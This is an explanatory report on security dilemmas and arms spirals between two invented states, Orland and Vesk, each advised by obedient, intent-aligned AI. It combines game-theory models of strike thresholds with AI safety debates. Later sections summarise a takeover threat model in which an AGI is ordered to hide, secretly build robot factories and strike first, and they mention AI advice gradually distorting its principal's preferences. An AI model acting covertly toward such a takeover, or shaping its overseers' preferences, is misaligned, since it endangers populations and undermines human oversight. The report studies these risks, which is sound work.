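# Security Dilemmas Between States Served by Obedient AI

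## What a security dilemma is, and what obedient AI adds

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how states that all want peace can still end up in an arms race or a war. The dilemma depends on what they call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them or enforce their promises, which leaves each state to see to its own defence. A newer question is what happens to the dilemma when every government has a capable AI that faithfully does what that government wants.

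Two invented states, Orland and Vesk, face each other across a river, and neither wants the other's land. Orland's generals worry that their garrison could hold the river for only a few days, so they buy long-range missiles that could hit an invader's depots and airfields. Vesk's generals see that the missiles could hit those airfields even if Vesk had not invaded. They can't be sure what Orland's government intends, or what a later one will, so Vesk moves two armoured brigades up to the river and orders missiles of its own. Orland now faces the threat it feared, with less warning than before, and takes this as proof that it was right to arm. Both states have spent heavily and are less safe. A spiral is a series of such rounds that leaves every side more heavily armed or closer to war than any of them wanted.

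The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought it was as old as human society. Wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority, each gathers power to escape the power of the others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time but was more pessimistic. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield believed that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion between them. If he was right, neither human nor AI advisers could help them much.

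The American political scientist Robert Jervis recast the security dilemma as a matter of degree. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked, given so gloomy a picture, "why are we not all dead?" His answer begins with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who work together trap a stag and eat well, but one who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the rest with nothing. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament, which is everyone's first choice. The next best outcome is to be armed while the others are not, followed by an arms race, and the worst is to be disarmed beside an armed neighbour. A state with these preferences is a security seeker, which prefers peace even to a successful attack and arms only out of fear. It may be fairly sure that its neighbour feels the same, but if it is wrong, it could cease to exist. Jervis adds a difficulty that the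 hunters do not have. A government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors to stay content.

A greedy state is one that would attack for gain even if it felt safe. Its preferences are closer to those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates.

### Threats that provoke and concessions that invite attack

A state that seeks only security and a greedy state can look the same to other states, since both buy missiles. The right response depends on which kind of state the rival is, and two models give opposite advice. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy and reads concessions as weakness, so conciliation invites attack and firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, so threats confirm its fears and provoke the hostility they were meant to prevent. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997),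 a restatement of Jervis's theory, treats the security dilemma as the spiral model's rational foundation, since states that have compatible goals and seek only security can still be drawn into competition and war, even when their leaders are not foolish.

Leaders make it worse, though. Jervis describes a common failure of empathy in which a government knows that its own arms are defensive, assumes that its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's objections as a sign of guilt. He cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty, at which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues them. It did not seem to occur to him that an innocent government might worry as well. A government that thinks like this also tends to believe that buying more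 arms is the safe choice when in doubt, because it counts only the financial cost.

States can also make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as if it only wanted security. British leaders in the 1930s believed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the origins of the First World War. They followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders, and Jervis judged that it helped destroy Europe. A good adviser therefore needs to know which kind of state is on the other side, as well as understand the security dilemma.

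### The two variables and the four worlds

Jervis's more lasting contribution was to ask when one state's gain in security comes at the expense of another's, and he found that two things matter.

One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend. In peacetime, the balance affects arms spending. If Vesk can offset each dollar that Orland spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, each response is smaller than the step that prompted it, and the arms race dies down. If defence costs more than attack, the responses don't shrink in this way. In a crisis, the balance affects whether a state does better to strike first or wait, given the forces already in place. If striking first is better, each side must allow for a preemptive strike, an attack by a state that believes the other is about to attack, and each knows that the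 other is doing the same.

The other variable is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Jervis illustrated this with the nuclear forces of the 1970s. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles before launch, so buying more of them did not reveal a state's intentions. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate for most military targets and were of little use against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A state that wanted to show it had no plans for a first strike could also decline to build anti-submarine weapons. Such restraint is a reassurance signal, an act that lowers suspicion because it requires a sacrifice that a security seeker would make more readily than a greedy state.

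The two variables together give four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | World 1, "doubly dangerous". Security seekers buy what aggressors buy, and crises tempt everyone to strike first. Closest case: Europe before 1914. | World 2. The dilemma exists but is milder, and security seekers can usually find policies that do not collide. Jervis thought most of history fits here. |
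| **Observers can tell them apart** | World 3. A state can arm without frightening others, but aggression may pay. Offensive purchases give warning. Jervis had only a hypothetical case: submarine missiles facing very good submarine hunters. | World 4, "doubly stable". A security seeker has no reason to buy offensive arms, so those who do buy them give themselves away. |

In 1914, Europe's leaders believed that they lived in the first world of the table, and they raced to mobilise accordingly. The war showed that trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. On Jervis's reading, the powers could have lived in the fourth world if their leaders had understood the technology they already owned. Germany, he argues, could have made itself safe behind strong defences, even with powerful enemies on both sides, and nobody would have had a reason to strike first that summer.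 One case is limited support for such a large claim, and Jervis concedes that war might have broken out anyway. But the case does suggest that leaders' beliefs about weapons can matter as much as the weapons, and advisers can change those beliefs.

### Why rational states fail to settle

The security dilemma explains alarm and arms races rather well, but the political scientist James Fearon thought that, in its usual form, it does not explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why states fight when both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of land or influence the war would end in. He considers a case almost exactly like that of Orland and Vesk, in which one insecure state arms and another becomes so insecure that it attacks. If the first state saw the attack coming, why did it not offer a deal? If it did not, why could the second state not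 have warned it?

In his example, two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole pot. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, if state A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B as fractions of what is at stake, then A expects *p* − *c*A from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B. Every division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B is better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists whenever war is costly.

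The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the survival of their states and that the stake can be divided. Fearon treats indivisible stakes, such as which prince gets a throne, as a possible third cause of war, but he doubts that they matter much, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. That leaves two main causes.

The first is private information, meaning facts about strength or intentions that one side knows and has reason to hide or misstate. Suppose both players in the $100 game are certain they would win. Each then values war at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Two rational players with the same information should not disagree like this, and sharing what they know would end the disagreement, but they have good reasons not to share it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan,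 while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved in a decade. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

A state's claim that it will fight reveals little, for the same reason. If Orland gave way whenever Vesk claimed it would fight, Vesk would always claim so, and Orland would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russian officials told Berlin that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. Acts that a less resolute state would not want to copy, such as calling up an army, reveal more, but they also bring war closer.

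The second answer is a commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later want to break. Both sides may then fight even if they know everything about each other. Fearon works out two versions of this problem that matter for the security dilemma.

In one of them, attacking first improves a state's chances of winning. Suppose that in the $100 game, whoever strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either player, after the $20 cost. To keep both from attacking, a settlement would have to give each of them at least $60, and there is only $100. Many splits are still better for both than an open war, but neither can trust the other to stick to one. If the first mover's chance were only 60 per cent, an attack would be worth $40, and any split between $40 and $60 would hold. So as the first-strike advantage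 grows, it narrows the bargaining range and eventually eliminates it. Fearon suspects that the narrowing usually matters more than the elimination. He notes that even in 1914, leaders who held extreme views about the value of moving first had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. The strike threshold, which requires a separate calculation, is how likely an attack must seem before a frightened state does better to strike first.

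The other version produces preventive war, a war begun now because the rival is expected to be stronger later. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 a year and both states value each year at nine-tenths of the year before, so that holding all of it forever is worth 10. Orland would win a war today with probability 0.3 and from next year on with probability 0.6. War reduces Vesk's payoff by 2. If Vesk fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, Orland will use its new strength next year to demand so much that Vesk is left with no more than a war then would bring, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 seen from today. Even if Orland gives up the whole territory this year, which is worth 1, Vesk gets only 2.8 by waiting. So it attacks. Orland would gladly promise to be moderate, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Fearon stresses that Vesk fears the peace it would have to accept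 later, and need not fear an invasion at all.

This second mechanism has already been applied to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds that they create a significant risk of war, especially the commitment problem. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in the terms used here it would mostly be preventive, because it would be driven by fear of a rival's future strength.

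Fearon's two causes of war do not neatly fit the case of two frightened states. The costs in his formulas are relative to what a state hopes to gain, so two security seekers who want nothing the other has face very high costs and have a very wide bargaining range. If each knew for certain that the other was a security seeker and would remain one, they would have almost nothing to fight over. Fearon illustrates the first-strike problem with two gunslingers who, unlike security seekers, would each most like to shoot the other in the back. For Orland and Vesk, the danger must come from doubt about motives, present or future. Fearon grants that such doubt is important and may aggravate every commitment problem he describes.

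### Obedient AI

Each government in a security dilemma might have an obedient AI to advise it. Obedient AI faithfully tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or government it serves. AI safety researchers call this intent alignment. The term in this sense comes from Paul Christiano, who defined it in 2018 and repeated the definition on AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast. By his definition, a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it is not.

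The definition deliberately covers only what the AI is trying to do, not how much it knows or how competent it is. An assistant who honestly tries to find out what her employer wants, but misjudges it, is aligned in this sense. Knowing more would make her more useful but not more aligned. The definition also leaves open whether the principal's wishes are good. An AI that acts on its own ethical values, or on everyone's interests at once, is instead value-aligned, and could refuse an order that an obedient AI would carry out.

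Orland and Vesk are two principals, though Christiano's "we" is easy to read as humanity, since his stereotypical bad case on the podcast is an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity and wants a world full of paperclips. Orland's AI tries to do what Orland's government wants, Vesk's AI does the same for Vesk, and both are perfectly intent-aligned. Neither AI has any duty to the other state except where its own government's interest requires one.

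Four assumptions hold throughout this report except where the evidence requires departing from them. The AI is competent, so it does not start or lose wars through miscalculation. It is loyal and has no aims of its own. The government sincerely wants safety and tells its AI so truthfully. Nothing malfunctions, which rules out hacked sensors and runaway weapons. Real governments and AI systems will fall short of all four assumptions. They are still useful because if war can happen even under these conditions, then making AI do what its principal wants, however successfully, will not by itself remove the danger.

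A competent AI can still lack information. Orland's AI can reason about what Orland's satellites and spies collect better than any general staff, but what Vesk's cabinet will want in ten years may not be settled yet. In most of the cases that follow, the AI only provides decision support, meaning assessments, forecasts or options for the people who decide.

Even so, the options that an adviser lists can shape the decision. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. Its author considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and he recommended building because it was better than being caught without a railway. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build. There is no reason to doubt his loyalty, and his reasoning about the cases he considered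 was sound.

A machine in his place might have added the missing case. It might also have correctly concluded that Russia could not be trusted to leave the desert alone, and recommended the railway more confidently than he did. The questions are therefore whether war can still follow when both sides have such a machine and everyone wants only to be safe, and whether the machine's advice makes that war more or less likely.

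## The view that loyal AI leaves the spiral in place

Some wars would become less likely if Orland and Vesk replaced their human advisers with obedient AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) lists ways a government can get into a major war more or less inadvertently, such as false alarms, poor communication, panic, misuse of authority, or a hurried decision that depends on who happens to be in the room. A competent and loyal machine should make all of these rarer. Several writers on AI and conflict nevertheless think war could still result from each side reasoning soundly about a rival it can't be sure of. They think this danger comes from the situation the two states face, so serving each government better does not remove it. This is easiest to see in a game where neither side makes mistakes or wants war.

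### The strike threshold

In a crisis, Orland and Vesk must each decide whether to strike or wait without knowing what the other has decided. If both wait, neither loses anything. A state that strikes while its rival waits suffers a loss *a* from deaths, retaliation by whatever forces it missed, and the anger of other states. A state that waits while its rival strikes suffers *b*, the worst result. If both strike at once, each suffers *c*, which is somewhat less than *b* because each state's attack destroys some of the weapons aimed at it.

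Suppose Orland's AI puts the probability that Vesk will strike at *q*. Waiting costs Orland *qb* on average, and striking costs (1 − *q*)*a* + *qc*. Striking is therefore the less bad option when

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. If *a* is 20, *b* is 100 and *c* is 80, the threshold is 0.5. When Orland's AI puts the chance of attack at 0.4, the expected loss is 40 from waiting and 44 from striking, so Orland should wait. At 0.6, the expected loss is 60 from waiting and 56 from striking, so it should strike. Both states are security seekers, since even a successful surprise attack leaves the attacker 20 worse off than peace would. But at 0.6 an AI that cares only about Orland's safety has to recommend the attack. A more loyal AI, or a cleverer one with the same information, would also recommend it.

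The situation is more dangerous when an attacker loses less by launching a surprise attack. If *a* falls to 5, the threshold falls to 0.2, and a one-in-four chance of attack is enough to justify striking first. Forces that can survive an attack make the situation safer. If most of Vesk's missiles would survive, Orland gains little by hitting them first, so *c* rises to perhaps 95 and the threshold to 0.8. If *c* were as high as *b*, striking first would never be worthwhile.

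*b* and *c* enter the formula only through their difference. If *b* were 1,000 and *c* were 980, the threshold would still be 0.5, so making war far worse for both sides doesn't by itself make either of them more patient. AI may well change all three costs, but the problem exists wherever the costs come from.

### How suspicion feeds on itself

A state can use the threshold to decide how to act on its estimate of *q*, but not to form that estimate. Orland's estimate depends on what it thinks Vesk fears, which depends on what Vesk thinks Orland fears, and so on. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether this "multiplier" effect could turn a small initial probability of attack into a large one, even between rational players who understood their predicament.

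Schelling's book opens the same study with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects him to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to fire first. Schelling adds that the problem doesn't require hostility. Two business partners face the same payoffs if each could run off with the joint funds and half suspects the other of planning to.

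Schelling's first attempt at a model assigned a probability to each link in the chain. *P*₁ is the chance that the rival would attack even if it feared nothing, *P*₂ the chance that the rival thinks this of us, *P*₃ the chance that it thinks we think this of it, and so on. The total chance of attack is 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…, which is 27 per cent if the first three are 10 per cent each and the rest are zero. Schelling rejected this model because a player has to guess each probability separately, with nothing connecting them. He wanted a model in which each side's expectations depend on the other's.

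A small change to the strike game produces one. Each government now knows its own *a*, but its rival knows only that *a* is somewhere between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. One government might fear its voters or the loss of its allies more than another does, and outsiders can't easily tell. The gap between *b* and *c* stays at 20, and every government still prefers peace to a successful surprise attack.

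Suppose both states begin by putting the chance that the other will attack at 0.4. Only a government whose *a* is below 13.3 would then strike, and only a third of the possible governments have an *a* that low. Each side's AI can work this out, and knows that the other's can too, so both states should lower their estimate to 0.33. At 0.33, only a quarter of governments would strike, and at 0.25 only a sixth (0.17). As this reasoning repeats, the estimate shrinks towards zero without either side sending a message.

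If both sides begin with a suspicion of 0.6, the same reasoning leads to war. Every government whose *a* is below 30 would strike, and these are three-quarters of all possible governments. Suspicion therefore rises to 0.75, at which every possible government would strike. In general, a suspicion of *q* leads a share *q*/(2(1 − *q*)) of governments to strike, up to the point at which all of them do, and the tipping point is 0.5. The rounds take place entirely in each side's reasoning about the other, without any missile moving or either side learning anything new, so faster reasoning only brings them to the same outcome sooner.

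In some situations, no starting level of suspicion is safe. If *a* lay between 0 and 20, a suspicion of one in twenty would lead one government in nineteen to strike, a suspicion of one in nineteen would lead one in eighteen to strike, and so on up to certainty.

So far, no government in the game is greedy. Suppose instead that a share *g* of governments would strike whatever they expected their rival to do, while the rest are security seekers with *a* between 0 and 40, as before. The chance of attack then has to satisfy

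*q* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*/(2(1 − *q*)).

The table gives the calmest outcome in which both sides' expectations are correct.

| Share of governments that are greedy | Chance that a given state strikes | Part of that chance that comes from frightened security seekers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 12% | 100% | 88% |

If one government in ten is greedy, most of the danger comes from governments that would rather have peace. If more than one in nine is greedy, war is the only possible outcome. Both AIs may recommend striking even if they know the exact share of greedy governments.

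The numbers are invented, but economists and political scientists have proved similar results in more general settings. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) studies two players deciding whether to buy weapons, each of whom almost certainly prefers that neither does. It shows that, under some conditions, a small chance that the other player is a type that always arms makes an arms race certain, though talks can help. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) also models states that are rational but unsure of each other's motives.

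In these models, mutual fear can lead to war but does not have to. If neither government is greedy, the strike game always has a peaceful equilibrium, because a state that is sure its rival will wait has no reason to attack. Schelling begins his formal analysis by assuming that two players who both see mutual restraint as the best outcome will choose it, though he admits that the assumption is questionable. Whether states end up at peace or at war depends on how suspicious they were to begin with, which the game does not explain. Capable advisers might help them reach the peaceful outcome. The game also probably overstates how often fear alone would lead to war, because each side decides only once, without knowing the other's choice, whereas real governments can usually wait another day, make a phone call or take half-measures.

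### Risk without a culprit

The same point about AI can be made without mathematics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to sorting the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Both categories lead analysts to look for a single person or engineer who should have behaved differently. They argue that in many situations the risk would be about the same even if that person had behaved better. They call such risks structural and compare them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

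Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising, which helped to start a war that came largely from defensive moves and uncertainty. The trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered. Their example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. In the strike game, this would lower *c* and therefore the threshold. They say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

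Structure can also affect how people use AI. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An army that fears falling behind could make a similar trade-off between safety and competitiveness with a warning system. One company's decision is weak evidence about armies, but it is a reason to doubt that governments in a security dilemma would deploy AI as carefully as the strike game assumes.

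People disagree about what the word "structural" implies about blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took it to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That fits the strike game, where each government does the best it can. It fits history less well, because governments' own earlier choices produce much of the structure. On Jervis's account, Germany could have relied on strong defences before 1914 but did not. A government that buys missiles that cannot survive an attack helps lower its rival's threshold for striking, and its AI could have warned it of this years before the crisis.

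Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that states often have to change their behaviour together. They cite as precedents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Whether anyone endorsed the war

In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published three linked posts by Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni about conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are roughly AIs that can match people at most intellectual work. The posts discuss whether research aimed at preventing such conflict would achieve anything that alignment research would not. The extra research would be redundant if intent alignment were enough to prevent conflict.

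Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni focus on what they call unendorsed conflict, which AGIs cause through a series of decisions that none of their human principals would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. This excludes wars that people knowingly want. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions required for a failure, in which unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned AGIs requires two conditions. First, an AI must either lack some ability that cooperation requires or misunderstand its principal's wishes about cooperation, such as how bad the principal thinks a particular war would be. Second, consulting the principal must fail to prevent the conflict.

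They think both could happen. Developers might commit early to a design that can't make believable promises or can't safely reveal what it knows. An AI's advice might gradually distort its principal's own preferences, so that consulting the principal no longer protects anyone. Or a catastrophe might leave the human overseers unable to step in.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, explains why intelligence might not be enough to escape the spiral. He starts from Fearon's two causes of war, private information and commitment problems, and adds miscoordination. Each side may commit to accepting only certain settlements without knowing the other's commitments, and the two sets may be incompatible. Better ways of making promises binding don't solve this and might make it worse. Clifton also suspects that early AGIs will be opaque to one another. They might know how to build more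 transparent successors, but a state that spends months building them could fall dangerously behind.

Clifton's full list of causes includes rational players settling on a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, which is how war can start in the strike game when no governments are greedy. He considers this unlikely and leaves it to an appendix. That seems fair for two well-informed AIs that both know their governments are security seekers, since they would have little reason to expect the worst. But once more than one government in nine is greedy, the game has no peaceful equilibrium, and the war becomes a case of private information, which Clifton does take seriously. The fear spiral is therefore most convincing when each side has good reason to wonder whether the other is greedy.

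It is less clear whether a strike ordered out of fear counts as unendorsed. Suppose Orland's AI reports a 60 per cent chance that Vesk is about to attack, and this is the best estimate possible from what Orland knows. After careful thought, Orland's president orders a strike, because her country's expected loss is 56 if it strikes and 60 if it waits. With the same information, she would do it again. But Vesk's president has made the same calculation about Orland and strikes at the same moment, so each country loses 80. Neither president would approve of the whole sequence of events if shown it.

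The definition does not settle the matter, because "reflection" is ambiguous. The president endorsed the strike if reflection means only thinking harder about what she knew, but not if it also includes learning what Vesk was thinking. It is probably more natural to say that she endorsed the strike but not the war. The fault tree doesn't fit the case well either. Orland's AI understood what its president wanted and consulted her, so neither of the required failures seems to have happened, unless being unable to reassure Vesk counts as lacking an ability that cooperation requires.

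This matters because the posts divide the work into fixing faults in the machine and, where principals endorse a conflict, making sure that people are not motivated to start one. The case of Orland's president fits neither category. She had no wish to start a war, but she needed some way to know that Vesk did not either, and to let Vesk know the same about her.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that aligning several AI systems does not sufficiently reduce the risk of a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between them, and that people cannot safely leave the problem to the systems themselves. It argues that the developers are better placed to coordinate on a solution, though they may not find one.

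### When the first attacker wins

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects something worse than a spiral between two cautious states. He thinks the first AGIs will follow orders, partly because the people who run AGI projects like power and partly because obedience is easier to build than good values. Unless somebody uses an AGI to stop everyone else from building one (a "pivotal act"), he expects more and more groups to control AGIs that can improve themselves. Any of these groups could order its AGI to hide, secretly build robot factories, and attack once it was strong enough. Herd describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

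Herd's argument depends more on greedy actors than on fear. He worries mainly about ruthless people who give the order while better people hold off, so the number of people controlling an AGI matters a great deal. If each controller independently had a 2 per cent chance of being ruthless, the chance that at least one was ruthless would be 17 per cent with nine controllers and 64 per cent with fifty. Herd notes that the world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, and he thinks a handful of governments with very powerful AI could survive for a while, though not indefinitely. Fear enters the argument because decent governments can make the same calculation. After discussing his post with readers, Herd concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even if it was risky.

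One of several objections from Herd's readers was that his premises conflict. If attacking first wins, then a pivotal act must be feasible, since a successful first attack is a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for both, and said he was concerned about who would use them first. He expects ethical people to hesitate longer.

Another commenter pointed out that every participant would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as winner-takes-all was likely to end in disaster, and a cooperative plan would probably be better for most participants, their AIs would tell them so unless ordered to be quiet. Herd agreed that this would help but was not sure that such a plan exists. The strike game gives another reason for caution, because both governments in it already know that peace would be better for both, but neither can tell from this whether the other will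 wait.

The most important objection concerns the offence-defence balance. A commenter argued that if AI lets resources grow exponentially, it should help defenders about as much as attackers. Herd replied that the worst actors would be the first to pursue growth without restraint, and that it is easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it. But he granted that the real balance is unknown. Another commenter was astonished to find no literature debating the question directly. Herd's conclusion depends on an attacker growing unnoticed for long enough to overwhelm everyone else. He argues that this is physically possible, but has no evidence that other states, whose own AGIs would be looking for such a build-up, would miss it.

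### Whether intent alignment is the wrong goal

If obedient AI leaves the danger in place or adds to it, perhaps researchers should not aim for it. John Nay argues for this in *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale). He expects that many people will have intent-aligned AGIs and that their intentions will conflict. The AGIs will carry out those intentions much faster than any human process can settle the conflicts. An AGI can't act as the judge, because the people affected, or their own AGIs, would not accept its rulings. Nay concludes that conflicts are likely to get out of control.

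Nay thinks AGI should instead adopt the values that societies have settled on through democratic processes, and keep up with them as they change. He suggests that solving intent alignment first could even do harm, because people with obedient AGIs would have great power and good reason to obstruct anything that took it away.

One commenter objected that every instruction carries an unstated condition not to disrupt the social order, so an AI that really followed its principal's intent would respect society too. Nay replied that many people intend to disrupt it. The case of Orland's president shows a different weakness in the objection. Her order to strike does carry an unstated wish to avoid war if at all possible, and her AI takes full account of it, but at a 60 per cent chance of attack it still has no better advice to give than to strike.

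The strike game supports Nay's conclusion with weaker assumptions. He assumes people want incompatible things, whereas Orland and Vesk want the same thing and can still end up at war. But his remedy doesn't obviously help them. He notes that the United States already has well-developed democratic procedures from which an AI could learn values. An AI that had learned its values from Orland's laws, courts and elections would be fairer to the people of Orland, but nobody in Vesk would have had a vote. Vesk would have as much reason to fear it as to fear an AI that obeyed Orland's president, unless Orland's voters had decided that losses in Vesk should count too.

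## The view that AI makes spirals faster and harder to stop

The costs of war are an input to the strike game, and the chances of winning are an input to Fearon's bargaining model. Some writers on AI and security expect capable AI to change these inputs in dangerous ways. They think it could make surprise attacks more advantageous, leave governments less time to check an alarm, make defensive and offensive forces harder to tell apart, and shift power so quickly that the state losing ground would rather fight early. Orland's AI could cause all of this by doing exactly what Orland's government asked.

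### Finding hidden weapons

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles can survive an attack because no rival knows where they all are. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI might find them by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals. If one state could then destroy the other's weapons in a single attack, both would be readier to strike first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to reduce the incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems".

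Fearon doubts that AI could deliver such a blow. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he writes that the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment, using a system that nobody can test under real conditions. If a state has 100 hidden launchers, and each attack on one has an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. The defender can also add decoys, or move its submarines to waters that submarine hunters cannot reach, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer.

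He thinks perfect missile defence is even harder, because missiles can change course at random and a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without one.

These replies are better evidence that a nuclear state would be safe from conquest than that it would avoid a spiral. Fearon's remedies include hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or inside the adversary's own country. A government that found a rival's bomb in one of its ports would be unlikely to conclude that the rival only wanted a secure deterrent. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could create new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more risk in an intense crisis where each side fears the other is about to shoot.

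He guesses that AI would favour the defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. Cyberattacks might even discourage offensives, since a general who cannot tell whether the enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. This assumes that both sides have similar AI. If only one side could remove every intrusion from its own systems while disabling the other's communications, it could gain a great deal from attacking, at least for a while. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the American military to use AI in ways that exploit deception and cyber resilience, among other things, so better searching does not necessarily mean that less stays hidden.

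There may be no general answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders in cyber conflict alone. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. For example, attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks, can watch them, and can recover from damage. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, but describes his assessments as preliminary.

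The balance may also depend on how far both sides have advanced, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find the same share of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. It has about nine usable flaws if each side finds 10 per cent, 25 if each finds half, nine again at 90 per cent, and one at 99 per cent. Better AI on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The example ignores the time defenders need to install repairs, which would prolong the dangerous stage. A state might also hurry because an attack that works this year may not work in three years.

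### Less time to check a warning

Suppose that on a tense day there is one chance in a thousand that Vesk has launched an attack. Orland's warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 per cent. A second, independent sensor of the same quality would raise that chance to 91 per cent if it also detected an attack, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if it did not. But if Vesk's weapons would land before anyone could consult the second sensor, Orland's president would have to decide how to respond when the chance of a real attack was only about 9 per cent.

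AI could take those minutes away by making attacks faster. It could also tempt governments to let machines retaliate without consulting anyone. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, notes in Kreps and colleagues that this would make the threat of retaliation more credible, as in the strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine. Orland might automate retaliation for purely defensive reasons, but Vesk would then have to worry about a response that no phone call could stop, and might automate its own.

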